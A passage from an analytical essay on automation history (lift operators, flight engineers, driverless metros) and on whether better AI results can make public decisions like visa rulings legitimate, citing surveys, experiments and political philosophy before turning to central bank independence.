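The operator of an early passenger lift opened and closed the doors, drove the car and brought it level with each floor by hand. In New York's Woolworth Building, a dispatcher followed the cars on a board of lamps and passed a call to the next car if the nearest was full. Operators made mistakes, and *Woolworth Building Elevators* attributes 85% of accidents in public lifts to the operation of doors.

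A broken rope could have killed everyone in the car, and an operator's chance of recovering from one, *r* in the fallback formula, was close to zero. A machine already did that job. Nichols, in *The Evolution of Elevators*, describes the automatic brake that Elisha Otis invented in 1852, which gripped the guide rails as soon as the rope gave way.

Inventors began to patent push-button lift controls in 1886, according to historian Lee Gray's Elevator World series, *The History of Operatorless Elevators*. An 1891 design needed only one push of a button to reach the right floor, and an 1895 patent described a system for "unskilled persons", especially in private houses. Such lifts were soon used in houses and small blocks of flats.

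Early push-button lifts were of little use in a busy office building. Gray explains that the car answered only one call at a time, so everyone else had to wait until it was free, and that it stopped level with the floor only if it travelled slowly. In some buildings, an operator ran the lift during the morning, noon and evening rushes, and passengers used push buttons for the rest of the day.

In 1925, a team at the Otis company filed patents for lifts that levelled themselves and collected everyone going in the same direction. One version had no operator, while another kept one to press the floor buttons, work the doors and start the car. According to Elevator World, the many switches on the control panel suggest that the inventors were reluctant to remove the operator, particularly from fast lifts in large buildings. Owners had a financial reason to remove operators. In 1927, an Otis representative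 estimated that running two lifts around the clock took four operators, who cost about $4,000 a year in total.

Automatic doors followed in 1948, and in 1950 Otis installed its first operatorless system for a busy office building, in Dallas. Time's *Goods & Services* reported that such a system in Evanston, Illinois, cost only 2.5% more to install than lifts that needed operators.

### The 1945 strike

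A popular story credits a strike with ending the job of lift operator. Henn told it on American public radio in *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*. The industry had a driverless lift by 1900, but people walked in, saw no operator and walked out again. In 1945, New York's lift operators went on strike and kept 1.5 million office workers from their jobs. Building owners demanded a change, and the industry set out to persuade the public that automatic lifts were safe.

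The timing doesn't fit this story well. The push-button lift of 1900 could not have served an office tower even if riders had liked it. New York's operators had also gone on strike before, for weeks in 1936 (Elevator World, *A Tin Hat at the Elevator Historical Society*) and at Radio City in 1943 (Dominion, *Skyscraper Liftmen on Strike*, 1943). Neither strike led owners to replace their operators on a large scale, probably because no automatic system could yet handle office crowds.

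New York did not lead in adopting such systems either. New Orleans got one a few months after Dallas, according to the Southeastern Architectural Archive (2011), and in a 1953 news item in the Pessimists Archive, manufacturers said Chicago had the most automatic office lifts. Nichols doesn't mention the strike in his history, but he works for Otis, and a manufacturer might prefer to leave out a labour dispute. The strike may have made New York's owners keener to buy automatic lifts, but engineering explains the date better.

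Henn says the public took more than 50 years to become comfortable with automatic lifts, but for most of that time no automatic lift could do the whole job in a busy building. Once one could, operator numbers fell fairly quickly. New York had 35,000 operators in 1950 and 10,000 in 1963, according to a union president quoted in Realtime 1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963).

Riders' unease still caused some delay. According to Elevator World's *Talking Elevators*, *The New Yorker* observed in 1954 that owners of new buildings had operators run their automatic lifts until tenants were brave enough to press the buttons themselves. Manufacturers also added recorded voice instructions for riders. For a few years, then, some operators were there mainly to reassure people. This reason for keeping operators depended on how reliable riders believed the lifts were, and it weakened as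 riders got used to them.

Some people in the industry also had doubts about operatorless lifts. Joshua Shirley, a construction supervisor at Otis, thought them impractical in busy offices. In 1950 he applied for a patent, described in Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design*, on a system that moved the operators to a console on the ground floor. There they would watch each car on television, ask passengers for their floor and press the button for them.

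In 1963, the Empire State Building employed 100 operators for its 74 lifts. Its managers planned to spend $2 million on 58 automatic lifts, dismiss 65 operators and recover the cost within five years, which implies a saving of at least $6,000 a year for each operator dismissed. But operators had also provided a kind of security that did not depend on how well the lift worked. Some young women refused to get into an empty automatic lift because they were afraid of crime, and some buildings put cameras in the lifts for a doorman to watch.

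### The only occupation of its kind

In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, Bessen (2016) examined what had happened by 2010 to the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census. Many had disappeared, but Bessen could attribute only one disappearance largely to automation, that of the lift operator. Boarding-house keepers disappeared for lack of customers, and telegraph operators because the telegraph became obsolete.

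Machines have usually taken over only some of the tasks in an occupation, and this can even increase employment. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the number of bank tellers rose.

Bessen's count is limited evidence about human fallbacks. It ends in 2010, long before current AI, and Bessen allows that AI might automate whole jobs. It also misses roles that disappear within a surviving occupation. A city can remove the drivers from one metro line while thousands of people elsewhere still drive trains.

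### Flight engineers

On many large jets of the 1960s and 1970s, a flight engineer sat behind the two pilots and managed the engines, fuel, electrical and hydraulic systems and cabin pressure. Some smaller jets flew with only two pilots from the mid-1960s. Boeing designed the 737 with much more automation than earlier airliners, but the first ones flew with a crew of three, partly because of the pilots' union's policy, according to ALPA's *Aviation's Safeguard*.

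In August 1980, the Federal Aviation Administration approved the new DC-9-80 jet for a crew of two. The pilots' union, ALPA, objected. In March 1981, President Reagan appointed a task force to review the decision, after an agreement with the union that averted a walkout, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* (1981).

The pilots' union, ALPA, argued that a third crew member could look out for other aircraft, relieve the pilots when they were busy and help if one of them became incapacitated. Manufacturers and airlines replied that automation had left the third person so little to do that they might get bored and distract the pilots. ALPA conceded that the third crew member might one day become unnecessary.

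McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981), in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*, agreed with the manufacturers and concluded that two people could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that a third "would not be justified in the interest of safety". Subject to certification, they expected the same of the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310, which were still in development.

Because airlines had flown jets with both sizes of crew for years, McLucas and his colleagues could compare their accidents. These are the rates for American passenger jets from 1971 to 1980:

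| Accident rate | Crew of two | Crew of three |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Two-person crews did better in the first three rows and worse in the last. Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant, and it came mostly from the Boeing 747, whose accidents were largely turbulence injuries. Rates per departure are more informative than rates per hour because most accidents happen near airports. Overall, the task force found the two safety records statistically indistinguishable.

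That doesn't prove that the third person made no difference. Investigators had linked only 74 accidents to the crew, too few to rule out a modest effect. In voluntary reports, crews of two seemed to stray from their assigned altitude more often. When crews of three reported a near-collision in which they had seen the other aircraft in time to avoid it, the third person had seen it first in 37% of cases. That is slightly more than the third expected if all three were equally good at spotting aircraft, so the third person was clearly helping to look. But the reports can't be used to tell how often the pilots would have seen the other aircraft in time without the third person, and McLucas and colleagues considered voluntary reports too unreliable to settle the matter.

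The task force had much better evidence about crews of two than regulators now have about airliners with one pilot, because airlines had already made more than 19 million departures with two-person crews. Money also mattered, because airlines wanted to save on wages and let the same pilots fly both the 757 and the 767. According to FlightLogic, Boeing had to convert the cockpits of about thirty 767s that it had started building for crews of three.

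The safety record since then shows no sign that removing the flight engineer did serious harm. In the 1970s, the yearly rate for American airlines reached one fatal accident per million departures. In 2024, when nearly all airliners had two-pilot cockpits, the worldwide rate was about 0.17 per million. But much of this improvement came from better engines, navigation and collision warnings, so a flight engineer might still have prevented a few of the accidents that happened.

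### Driverless metros

Engineers grade the automation of metro trains from 1 to 4. At grade 1, a driver runs the train, with automatic protection against mistakes such as speeding. At grade 2, the train drives itself between stations, but a driver sits in the cab, usually works the doors and takes over if something goes wrong. At grade 3, the train has an attendant on board but no driver. At grade 4, the train can run with no staff on board.

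The first automated metros opened in 1981. By the end of 2023, 60 cities had at least one grade 4 line, up from 13 in 2000, according to *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025) by UITP, the international association of public transport. These lines totalled 2,279 km, or 11% of the world's metro network. UITP's earlier *World Report on Metro Automation* (2020) counted 64 lines in 42 cities at the end of 2018, totalling 1,026 km. UITP expected the length to triple by 2023 if projects kept to schedule, but it only slightly more than doubled.

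More than 40 years after the first automated metros, trains on almost 90% of the network still carried a driver or attendant. Doubts about the technology don't seem to be the main reason. RATP Dev's *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro*, a 2026 study by a metro operator, reports that new lines increasingly have driverless trains as standard. Converting an old line is much harder, because engineers have to replace its systems without disrupting service, and staff have to change jobs.

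RATP Dev describes automated metros as very safe. Computers control the train's speed continuously, and doors along the platform keep people off the track. The service is also more reliable because it doesn't depend on drivers being available, so an operator can add trains at short notice. But RATP Dev has a commercial interest in automation, and it based its study on interviews with others in the industry and on its own group's expertise. A comparison of accident rates could also mislead, because driverless lines tend to be newer and to have platform doors. If fewer passengers fall onto the track, the doors may be the reason, and a line with drivers could have them too.

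Some driverless lines have kept an attendant, including London's Docklands Light Railway, which opened in 1987, and line 11 of the Barcelona metro, both listed at grade 3 in Wikipedia's *List of driverless train systems*. Passengers may want staff there even if the train can run without them. An executive at an engineering firm told RATP Dev that Americans can feel insecure on a driverless train with no staff in sight, and the study recommends a visible human presence in some places, especially when a line is new.

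### What made removal possible

| | Lift operator | Flight engineer | Metro driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from working technology to removal | About 60 years from the first push-button lifts to busy offices, then 13 years for New York to lose most of its operators | About 15 years from the first jets with a crew of two to the task force's report | None on lines built without drivers, over 40 years and counting on many others |
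| Is it safe to stop? | Usually | Not in flight | Usually, though leaving a tunnel can be hard |
| Closed environment? | Yes, a shaft | Partly, with air traffic control | Yes, a separate track |
| Are failures visible? | Mostly | Partly, through instruments and warnings | Mostly |
| Machine backup | Automatic brake | Duplicate systems | Automatic braking, often with platform doors |
| What tipped the decision | A system that could handle office crowds, and lower wage costs | An official safety review, and lower wage costs | The need for frequent trains on busy new lines |

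The flight engineer's case fits these conditions worst, because an aircraft can't stop in the air, while lifts and driverless trains can usually stop without putting anyone in danger. But two trained people remained in the cockpit, so the case provides little evidence about removing the last person. Three cases are too few to show which conditions are essential.

The machines were also proven in easier settings first. Private houses had push-button lifts before offices did, and small jets flew with two-person crews before large ones did. Metro operators mostly began with new lines, where they could design the track, stations and trains for automation. Owners and regulators could therefore learn from years of experience before they removed people from more demanding work.

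Reliability was necessary in all these cases, but it didn't by itself determine when the human role was removed. Some owners of automatic lifts kept paying operators to reassure tenants. Two airlines still flew the 737 with three crew members in 1981, though regulators had approved it for two. Many cities keep metro drivers because conversion is expensive and difficult. An instrumental reason for human involvement can therefore fade years before the role is removed.

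### Where the human work went

Some of the operator's work moved to other people. Receptionists and security guards now greet visitors and direct them to the right office (ECN, 2019). Mechanics still inspect and repair lifts, and trapped passengers can call for help. In the 1950s, a recorded voice in one automatic lift told passengers to ring an alarm bell for the engineer if the car broke down. Modern lifts can have voice, video and text links, and companies can monitor them remotely, according to Elevator World's *The Same as It Was*.

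Metro staff moved to control centres, maintenance and stations. A manager at JR East, a Japanese railway company, told RATP Dev that the company wanted staff to spend more time on customer service and less on running trains. Automatic systems and the two remaining pilots took over the flight engineer's work, while mechanics on the ground remained responsible for repairs.

In lifts and metros, the people who handle failures no longer work in each machine but in teams that look after many machines. This saves money and can also keep people in practice. If a lift breaks down once in 1,000 days, an operator who worked in it every day would deal with a breakdown about once every three years, but a mechanic responsible for 500 such lifts would deal with one every two days. Bainbridge's worry that people lose skills they rarely use applies much less to the mechanic.

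A shared team works well if the machines rarely fail together or if people can wait safely for help. A power cut can stop every lift in a district, and mechanics may take hours to reach them all, but most trapped passengers will be uncomfortable and unharmed. The robotaxis that stalled in San Francisco, by contrast, got in the way of emergency crews.

A few lift operators remain. At Churchill Downs, the racecourse that hosts the Kentucky Derby, they give directions and discreetly check visitors' wristbands. People protested when New York's transport authority announced plans to reassign about two dozen operators from five of its deepest subway stations. Modern lifts don't need a person to drive them, but passengers may value having an operator there for other reasons.

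### Roles that came back

Lifts, cockpits and metros are well-known cases because the person left and things went well. If a company removes a role, regrets it and hires people again, few histories will mention it. A fair test would list every role that a machine seemed ready to take over in, say, 1950, and follow each one. Bessen's census comparison comes closest, because it starts from the full list of occupations, but it doesn't show how many employers removed a human fallback and later restored it.

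Regulators recently restored the second pilot on older Cessna Citation jets by ending the exemptions that had let one pilot fly them alone. Carmaking may offer another example. According to ECN, Elon Musk said that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake" and that people are underrated. But he was talking about production, not about people who stand by in case a machine fails, and he didn't identify any jobs that came back.

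Both examples suggest that a role can be restored if the skills still exist. An airline that wants a second pilot can hire one, because other airlines still train them. It would struggle to find a flight engineer, and its cockpits no longer have a place for one.

### General-purpose AI

General-purpose AI meets these conditions in some uses but not in others. A system that suggests diagnoses can stop safely if a doctor is available to take over, but an AI agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new database might leave them unusable. General-purpose AI also operates in a far less closed environment than a lift shaft, since people can ask it for almost anything and agents can act on the open internet. A closed environment makes reliability much easier to demonstrate, but it isn't strictly necessary, since robotaxis already drive on public streets with nobody at the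 wheel.

Many AI failures, such as missed diagnoses, are much harder to notice than a stuck lift. Machine backups for AI are also less independent than a lift's brake, which works mechanically even if the electronic controls fail. A second AI model may accept the same false claims as the first, as Gorbett and colleagues found. A lift controller also does one job for decades, while a supplier may replace a hospital's AI model every few months.

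The older cases may also make people seem harder to replace than they now are. Operators and drivers moved to other work because the machines of their time couldn't do it. A talking lift of the 1950s had about six recorded messages, so a building still needed people to answer questions and deal with the unexpected. AI can already do some of this work, and it may be able to do much of the work of control-room staff and receptionists. So human work may not move elsewhere as it did when lifts and metros were automated.

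Owners can create some of the missing conditions. Metro builders created a closed environment by building separate tracks and adding platform doors. Utah's prescription pilot similarly limits the AI system to simple renewals. A hospital could delay an agent's actions to give staff time to cancel them, or let it change only copies of records until someone has tested the result. Such limits make it safer to remove people, but they reduce the flexibility for which the hospital bought a general-purpose system.

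## Whether good results can make machine decisions legitimate

Even if people no longer catch a machine's errors or take over when it fails, their involvement may still help make its decisions legitimate. Suppose a visa office's caseworkers decide 95% of applications correctly, and a new machine decides 99% correctly. If the office lets the machine decide alone, fewer applicants will suffer from mistakes. Whether the applicants and the public then have good grounds to accept its decisions depends on how far good results can make decisions legitimate.

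### The right to rule and belief in that right

*Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) distinguishes prescriptive and descriptive meanings of "legitimacy". In the prescriptive sense, a government is legitimate if it has a right to rule, which many philosophers think gives citizens a duty to obey. In the descriptive sense, it is legitimate if people believe it has that right. A dictator may win people's trust with propaganda and still have no right to rule. A court may lose people's trust by correctly acquitting a defendant whom everyone hates.

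Surveys measure only whether people believe an authority is legitimate. Most people telling a pollster that they would accept a machine deciding visa applications wouldn't give it the right to decide them, just as a poll can't make a defendant guilty. But this belief also affects results, because people who regard an authority as legitimate tend to obey it without force. Engel reports that the most important source of compliance with almost any law is how people feel the administration or the courts have treated them or those close to them.

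### Input, output and throughput

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from citizens' participation, for example when they elect the parliament that writes visa rules. Output legitimacy comes from the quality of the results, such as quick decisions that admit the people the rules are meant to admit. In 2013, Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which comes from the quality of the procedure between input and output. A visa office has more of it if it follows its own rules, gives reasons and hears complaints.

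Output legitimacy became prominent as a defence of the European Union. Voters have only indirect influence over much of what the EU does, but its defenders could point to achievements such as the common market. Because the idea already served to justify decisions made at some distance from voters, it is easy to extend to machines:

1. Public decisions are legitimate partly because of their results.
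2. Better machines produce better results.
3. Better results can make up for less human participation.
4. So as machines improve, public decisions need less human participation to be legitimate.

The conclusion doesn't follow without the third step, which people who make this argument often leave out. Suppose we could score each source of legitimacy out of ten. The caseworkers score 5 for input, 5 for throughput and 5 for output, and the machine scores 2, 4 and 9. If a decision is legitimate whenever the total reaches 15, the machine is as legitimate as the caseworkers. If a decision needs at least 4 from every source, the machine fails because it scores only 2 for input, and it would still fail with a 10 for output.

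Schmidt's own view is between these two. She thinks more output can compensate for less input, and the reverse, but throughput works differently. A corrupt or secretive procedure undermines legitimacy even if the policies are good, and an excellent procedure doesn't make up for bad policies. On this view, a visa machine that never explained its refusals might be illegitimate even if it was very accurate.

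The word "participation" also covers both citizens and officials. Citizens participate by voting, campaigning and objecting, and they can still do all of this when a machine replaces a caseworker, since nobody elected the caseworker. But the caseworker may be a link between voters and decisions. According to Engel, German constitutional law requires that officials who exercise public power owe their posts to a government that parliament put in office. Private bodies can exercise such power only with an explicit justification, such as superior expertise. German law thus already allows good results to justify some departures from the usual chain of appointment, but only as exceptions.

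### Does being right give anyone authority?

The American philosopher Richard Arneson defends the third premise in its strongest form. *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy* (2003) starts from the fact that a vote is a small share of power over other people. Arneson argues that nobody has a basic right to such power, so those who hold it need a justification that considers everyone it affects. For him, the only such justification is that the arrangement produces morally better results than the alternatives, judged by standards that don't refer to democracy, such as how well people's fundamental rights are protected. If some other system reliably did better, people would have no right to democracy that could rule it out.

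If Arneson is right, the case for human participation in public decisions is entirely instrumental, but it wouldn't necessarily fade quickly. Elections let people dismiss a government that has gone badly wrong, and a society would need extraordinary evidence before giving up that way of correcting errors. Taking part in politics may also make people better informed and harder to oppress, and Arneson can count these benefits as results.

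David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this entitles them to rule. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy". A neighbour who knows more about nutrition than you do may be right about what you should eat, but this doesn't give them authority over your diet.

Estlund holds that political power needs a justification that every reasonable person could accept. He argues that any claim that a particular group is wise enough to rule fails this test, because someone could reasonably suspect the group of biases that nobody has yet identified. Educated people, for example, might govern worse than their knowledge suggests if they also share the prejudices of their class. Estlund still thinks results matter, since tossing a coin would treat everyone equally but few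 people would want to choose laws that way. He thinks democracy has authority partly because all reasonable people can agree that it tends to do better than chance.

Estlund also allows that usefulness can create authority. After a plane crash, a flight attendant tells an unhurt passenger to help the injured. The passenger never agreed to take orders, but refusing to agree would be wrong, so he thinks the passenger must obey anyway. Someone might argue that it would also be wrong to refuse the guidance of a machine that could stop an epidemic. That argument is much weaker for visas and parking permits, where refusing the machine would do far less harm.

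Arneson could reply to Estlund that the victims of a worse system also deserve a justification. If a fair procedure wrongly deports 500 people a year and a machine would wrongly deport 100, the fact that reasonable people could all accept the procedure is little comfort to the 400 people the machine would have spared. The argument that judges should be people who could themselves stand trial faces the same objection.

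But Estlund's objection applies mainly to a machine that is supposed to rule because it is right. Engel points out that traffic lights replaced police officers at junctions long ago. Drivers who stop at a red light are obeying the law that put the light there, and they must stop even if they can judge the traffic better themselves. If a parliament tells an office to use a machine for visa decisions and can end its use, the machine's authority comes from parliament too. Under Estlund's objection, a machine could then replace the caseworkers but not the parliament.

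### What counts as a better result

The second premise, that better machines produce better results, assumes a standard for judging results. The visa machine is 99% accurate at applying its rules, but that doesn't show whether the country should admit more nurses or fewer. Engel observes that social problems usually have more than one solution, and that each favours different groups.

AI models also differ in their values. Engel and two colleagues gave four leading models versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people by sacrificing one. All four were more willing than human participants to pull a lever that would divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. When the only way to stop the trolley was to push a person off a bridge, Claude was very hesitant, while Gemini, Llama and Mistral were willing. When the researchers told the models which moral theory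 to follow, Gemini adapted well, but Llama hardly changed. Newer models may behave differently, but a government that uses a model to draft rules should still find out what values it has.

Some choices about values become less pressing as machines improve. *Determinants of Citizen Acceptability of Predictive Tools in Children's Social Care* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2025) describes a planned British survey about tools that help social workers screen reports about children. Respondents were to imagine that, of every 100 children referred, social workers alone wrongly close the cases of 10 who are at risk and wrongly investigate 10 who are safe. A tool might reduce one kind of mistake more than the other, so somebody has to decide which is worse. A perfect tool would make neither mistake, so nobody would have to choose. But greater accuracy would not settle how a council should divide its spending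 between children and the elderly.

### Whether people can see better results

Even if a machine's results are better by an agreed standard, people may not notice. The visa machine cuts wrong decisions from 500 in every 10,000 to 100, but each applicant sees only one decision, and newspapers will probably report some of the remaining 100. Engel warns that transparency can reduce trust by making occasional mistakes widely known.

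Two German experiments tested how people judge the same kind of decision when AI is involved. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes the first, which Starke and Lünich published in 2020. They showed 572 people how the EU divides its annual budget between policy areas. One group read that EU politicians had decided the split, another that an AI system would decide it alone, and a third that an AI system would make proposals for politicians to pass.

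Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis?*, then asked 1,205 people about choosing sites for wind turbines. In one version, a council of citizens selected possible sites. In the other, an AI system selected them, using data that included local acceptance of wind power. A regional authority made the final decision in both. Participants in both experiments gave ratings from 1 to 5, and the table shows the difference that AI made.

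| What people rated | EU budget: AI alone, compared with politicians | EU budget: AI proposes, compared with politicians | Wind turbines: AI proposes, compared with a citizens' council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' chance to take part (input) | −0.49 | −0.26 | −0.23 |
| Fairness of the process (throughput) | −0.35 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Whether it would achieve its goals (output) | −0.22 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
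| Agreement with the decision (output) | −0.35 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

All three groups in the first experiment saw the same budget, but people thought it would achieve less, and agreed with it less, if AI alone had chosen it. Output legitimacy, in the descriptive sense, therefore depends partly on who produced the output and doesn't rise automatically with its quality. However, the participants were volunteers with more education than average, and nobody told them that the AI had a better record than politicians.

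Participants rated the process and results about as highly when people made the final decision as when no AI was involved. They weren't told whether the politicians or the authority ever changed a proposal, so they might have been just as satisfied with officials who approved everything. Such officials might maintain people's belief that decisions are legitimate while adding little to any right to make them.

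Lünich and colleagues point out that the wind study doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because a citizens' council offers far more participation than ordinary planning does. Even so, the difference in input legitimacy was only 0.23 points. The researchers also told some participants that energy had become a matter of national security, to see whether this would make them more willing to accept AI, but found no sign that it did.

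### Accuracy against human involvement

If people want human involvement because machines make mistakes, they should want it less when they hear that a machine is more accurate. The two German experiments can't show this because they didn't vary accuracy, but two other studies did.

In *Governing algorithmic decisions*, Waldman and Martin showed Americans recruited online 30 short descriptions each of public decisions, ranging from which potholes to repair to whom to release on parole. One group of 294 people rated decisions by a computer program, and another of 305 rated decisions by humans. The descriptions gave error rates from 10% to 50%. People used a slider from −100 to +100 to show how far they agreed that the decision was legitimate.

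| Program's stated error rate | Average legitimacy rating |
|---|---|
| 10% | 17.7 |
| 20% | −0.1 |
| 30% | −9.2 |
| 40% | −19.7 |
| 50% | −25.6 |

Each additional 10 percentage points of error lowered the rating by about 11 points for programs and 15 for humans, so people punished human mistakes more. Oversight also affected the rating. It was 11 points higher when the organisation hired a professional to oversee the program than when it only told citizens about the program, and 34 points higher than when it did neither. Compared with only telling citizens, hiring an overseer therefore raised the rating about as much as cutting the program's error rate by 10 percentage points.

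Compared with notice, the overseer added 19 points for parole, 17 for police patrols and 13 for health services, but only 2 for potholes, which was not statistically significant. People may have assumed that the overseer would correct the errors they had just read about, in which case this benefit should shrink as machines improve. Or they may have wanted somebody to be responsible when the stakes were high. Average ratings can't separate these explanations. The study also provides little evidence about very reliable machines, because even its best program was wrong 10% of the time.

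Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, come closest to testing whether the wish for human involvement fades. In December 2019 they ran a conjoint experiment, asking 2,143 people in Britain to choose between pairs of imagined systems for processing visas and parking permits. They varied each feature at random to estimate how much it changed the chance that people would choose a system. The algorithm was right 80%, 90% or 99% of the time, and human administrators' share of the decision was 0%, 25%, 50% or 75%. The table shows the effects in percentage points.

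| Change to the system | Visas | Parking permits, little official discretion | Parking permits, much official discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rises from 80% to 99% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Human share rises from none to 75% | +4 | +3 | +1 |
| Applicants lose the right to appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |

Accuracy mattered far more than human involvement. In the middle row, only the effect for visas was significant at the usual 5% level. Horvath and colleagues suggest that people may judge legitimacy more by whether results are accurate and cheap than by whether a human is involved. The right to appeal also mattered more than the human share of the decision.

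Horvath and colleagues expected human involvement to make people more tolerant of inaccurate systems, but they found little evidence of this. For visas, the best estimate is that the benefit of a 75% human share was two points smaller when the algorithm was 99% accurate than when it was 80% accurate, with a margin of error of about four points either way. Since the average benefit was only four points, it could have disappeared at 99% accuracy or grown slightly. The experiment was therefore too imprecise to rule out that the benefit fades as accuracy improves.

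The preference for more human involvement in visa decisions came mainly from people who generally prefer dealing with an official to using an app. If that general preference is habit, it could weaken as people get used to machines, even if the machines don't become more accurate. Unease about automatic lifts weakened as people got used to them.

Other studies disagree about how much accuracy matters. Bogiatzis-Gibbons describes two experiments on medical diagnosis, one in which accuracy had the largest effect and one in which human involvement and explanations mattered more. The second experiment described accuracy only in words, such as "somewhat better" than a doctor, which may have made accuracy seem less important.

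### Why people want a say

If people want a say only because it gets them better results, a machine that gave them those results would remove their reason for wanting one. Engel describes a laboratory experiment that he and two colleagues published in 2024. Participants did a tedious task for money and were supposed to pay 30% of it in tax, which would go to one of ten organisations. By default, a random draw chose the organisation, but participants could pay for a vote instead. The more influence the vote gave them, the more they were willing to pay for it and the more honestly they paid their tax.

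Engel and his colleagues concluded that people wanted a vote mainly to send the money where they wanted it to go, rather than to participate for its own sake. Most participants believed, correctly, that others would also vote for organisations they themselves found acceptable. But the only alternative to voting was a random draw, so people could get a better result only by voting. To see whether people would give up their say for good results, the researchers would have had to offer a third option, such as an expert or a machine with a good record of choosing organisations that participants like.

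People can also see a decision as more legitimate even when they still dislike its result. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes a system in which an AI interviewer asks people about their experiences of a policy issue and a display lets others explore the answers. In a randomised experiment with 181 people, all participants faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who used the display rated the process as more legitimate and said they understood other people's views better. Because an AI conducted the interviews, the benefit of hearing one another may not require a human official.

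Officials may value human judgment more than the public does. In *Algorithmic governance* (2025), Hillo, Vento and Erkkila compared 3,245 Finnish citizens with 842 senior administrators, using hypothetical automated decisions in child protection. Both groups found the decisions more legitimate if the system was transparent and a human had discretion, but the effects were larger among the administrators. Administrators may know better how often unusual cases need judgment, or they may be defending their profession. Public acceptance alone might not persuade the officials who would have to introduce such a system.

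### What surveys about imagined systems can show

Most people will never choose a visa system for a government, so researchers have to ask them about hypothetical choices. Bogiatzis-Gibbons notes that people often say they would pay more for something than they really would, but also that an earlier conjoint experiment about immigration matched real decisions fairly well. Such surveys are therefore reasonable evidence of which features matter most to people, but weaker evidence of how they would react if a machine refused them.

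These experiments also tell respondents exactly how accurate a system is, and respondents have little reason to doubt it. Real applicants would have to trust a figure from the government or a supplier. The German and British experiments also took place before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when few people had talked to a capable AI system. A visa office could run a better test by randomly assigning applications to machines or caseworkers, telling applicants which had decided, and comparing how many refused applicants in each group appealed or said the decision was fair. Repeating the test as the machine improved would show whether the difference between the groups shrank.

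### The part that depends on reliability

If a caseworker makes visa decisions more legitimate by preventing wrong refusals, the caseworker is needed less as the machine makes fewer wrong refusals. Officials who choose between kinds of error are also needed less as errors become rarer, and so, to some extent, are appeals. People's wish for reassurance should fade too, but only as they come to trust the machine.

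Even if a machine is accurate, somebody must still decide whom the country should admit, authorise the machine, and change or withdraw it. Engel notes that a democratic government stays legitimate only if it is open to change, including defeat at the next election. A machine that voters couldn't remove would fail this test even if it never misapplied a rule. Arneson would keep such powers only as long as they led to better results, but Estlund holds that they are part of what gives a decision authority.

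Legitimacy's contribution to *B*(*r*) in the opening inequality, *B*(*r*) > *c*, therefore probably falls as the machine's reliability *r* rises, but then levels off above zero. Whether the remaining contribution is worth the cost depends on what people do in the process. A parliament that sets the rules for a million visas, or a tribunal that hears the few cases applicants dispute, costs little per decision. A caseworker who approves every application costs much more, and adds little to legitimacy once the machine is accurate and gives reasons, and applicants can appeal to a person. Legitimacy therefore remains an instrumental reason for people to decide what machines are for, but is a much weaker reason for them to approve each decision.

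## Decisions handed to central banks and other expert bodies

In most rich democracies, elected politicians have handed control of interest rates to a central bank, and ministers who dislike its decisions usually can't change them. Central banks are expert bodies, institutions whose unelected members make public decisions under a mandate from elected politicians. Other expert bodies license medicines or regulate competition. If good results can justify giving such power to experts, they might also justify giving it to an AI system that gets better results.

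### Why politicians gave up interest rates

Low interest rates encourage spending, which raises employment for a while and prices later. A government that faces an election in six months can take credit for the jobs before the inflation arrives. Richard Nixon pressed the chairman of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, for looser monetary policy before the 1972 election, as his White House tapes show.

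The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that even a well-meaning government with no election to win has this problem. Robert Barro and David Gordon published a simple version in 1983. Firms and unions agree on wages according to the inflation they expect, πᵉ. The government then chooses actual inflation, π. Inflation is harmful, but if it is higher than expected, labour becomes cheaper and firms hire more people. The government wants to make this loss as small as possible:

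½π² − β(π − πᵉ),

where β measures how much it values the extra jobs. Once wages are fixed, the government can't change πᵉ, and the loss is smallest when π = β. But firms and unions can work this out too, so they expect inflation of β from the start. Inflation then surprises nobody and creates no extra jobs. If β is 5, the country has 5% inflation and nothing to show for it. Everyone would be better off with zero inflation, but nobody would believe a promise of it, because the government would gain by breaking the promise after wages were fixed.

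Kenneth Rogoff's remedy, proposed in 1985, was to appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. If the banker counts the harm from inflation four times as heavily, the same calculation gives inflation of β/4, or 1.25%. But such a banker will do too little for employment when, for example, oil prices jump. Rogoff therefore wanted a banker who cared more about inflation than the public did but still gave some weight to employment.

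In this theory, the central banker gets better results than the finance minister without needing to know more, because the banker has different aims and is free to act on them.

### How good the results were

Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993) compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988, scoring each central bank's independence from 1 to 4. These are six of them:

| Country | Independence score | Average inflation |
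|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 4 | 3.0% |
| Switzerland | 4 | 3.2% |
| United States | 3.5 | 4.1% |
| Britain | 2 | 6.7% |
| Italy | 1.75 | 7.3% |
| New Zealand | 1 | 7.6% |

Countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation, and Alesina and Summers found no sign that these countries had slower growth or higher unemployment. Many governments made their central banks independent in the decade after their study.

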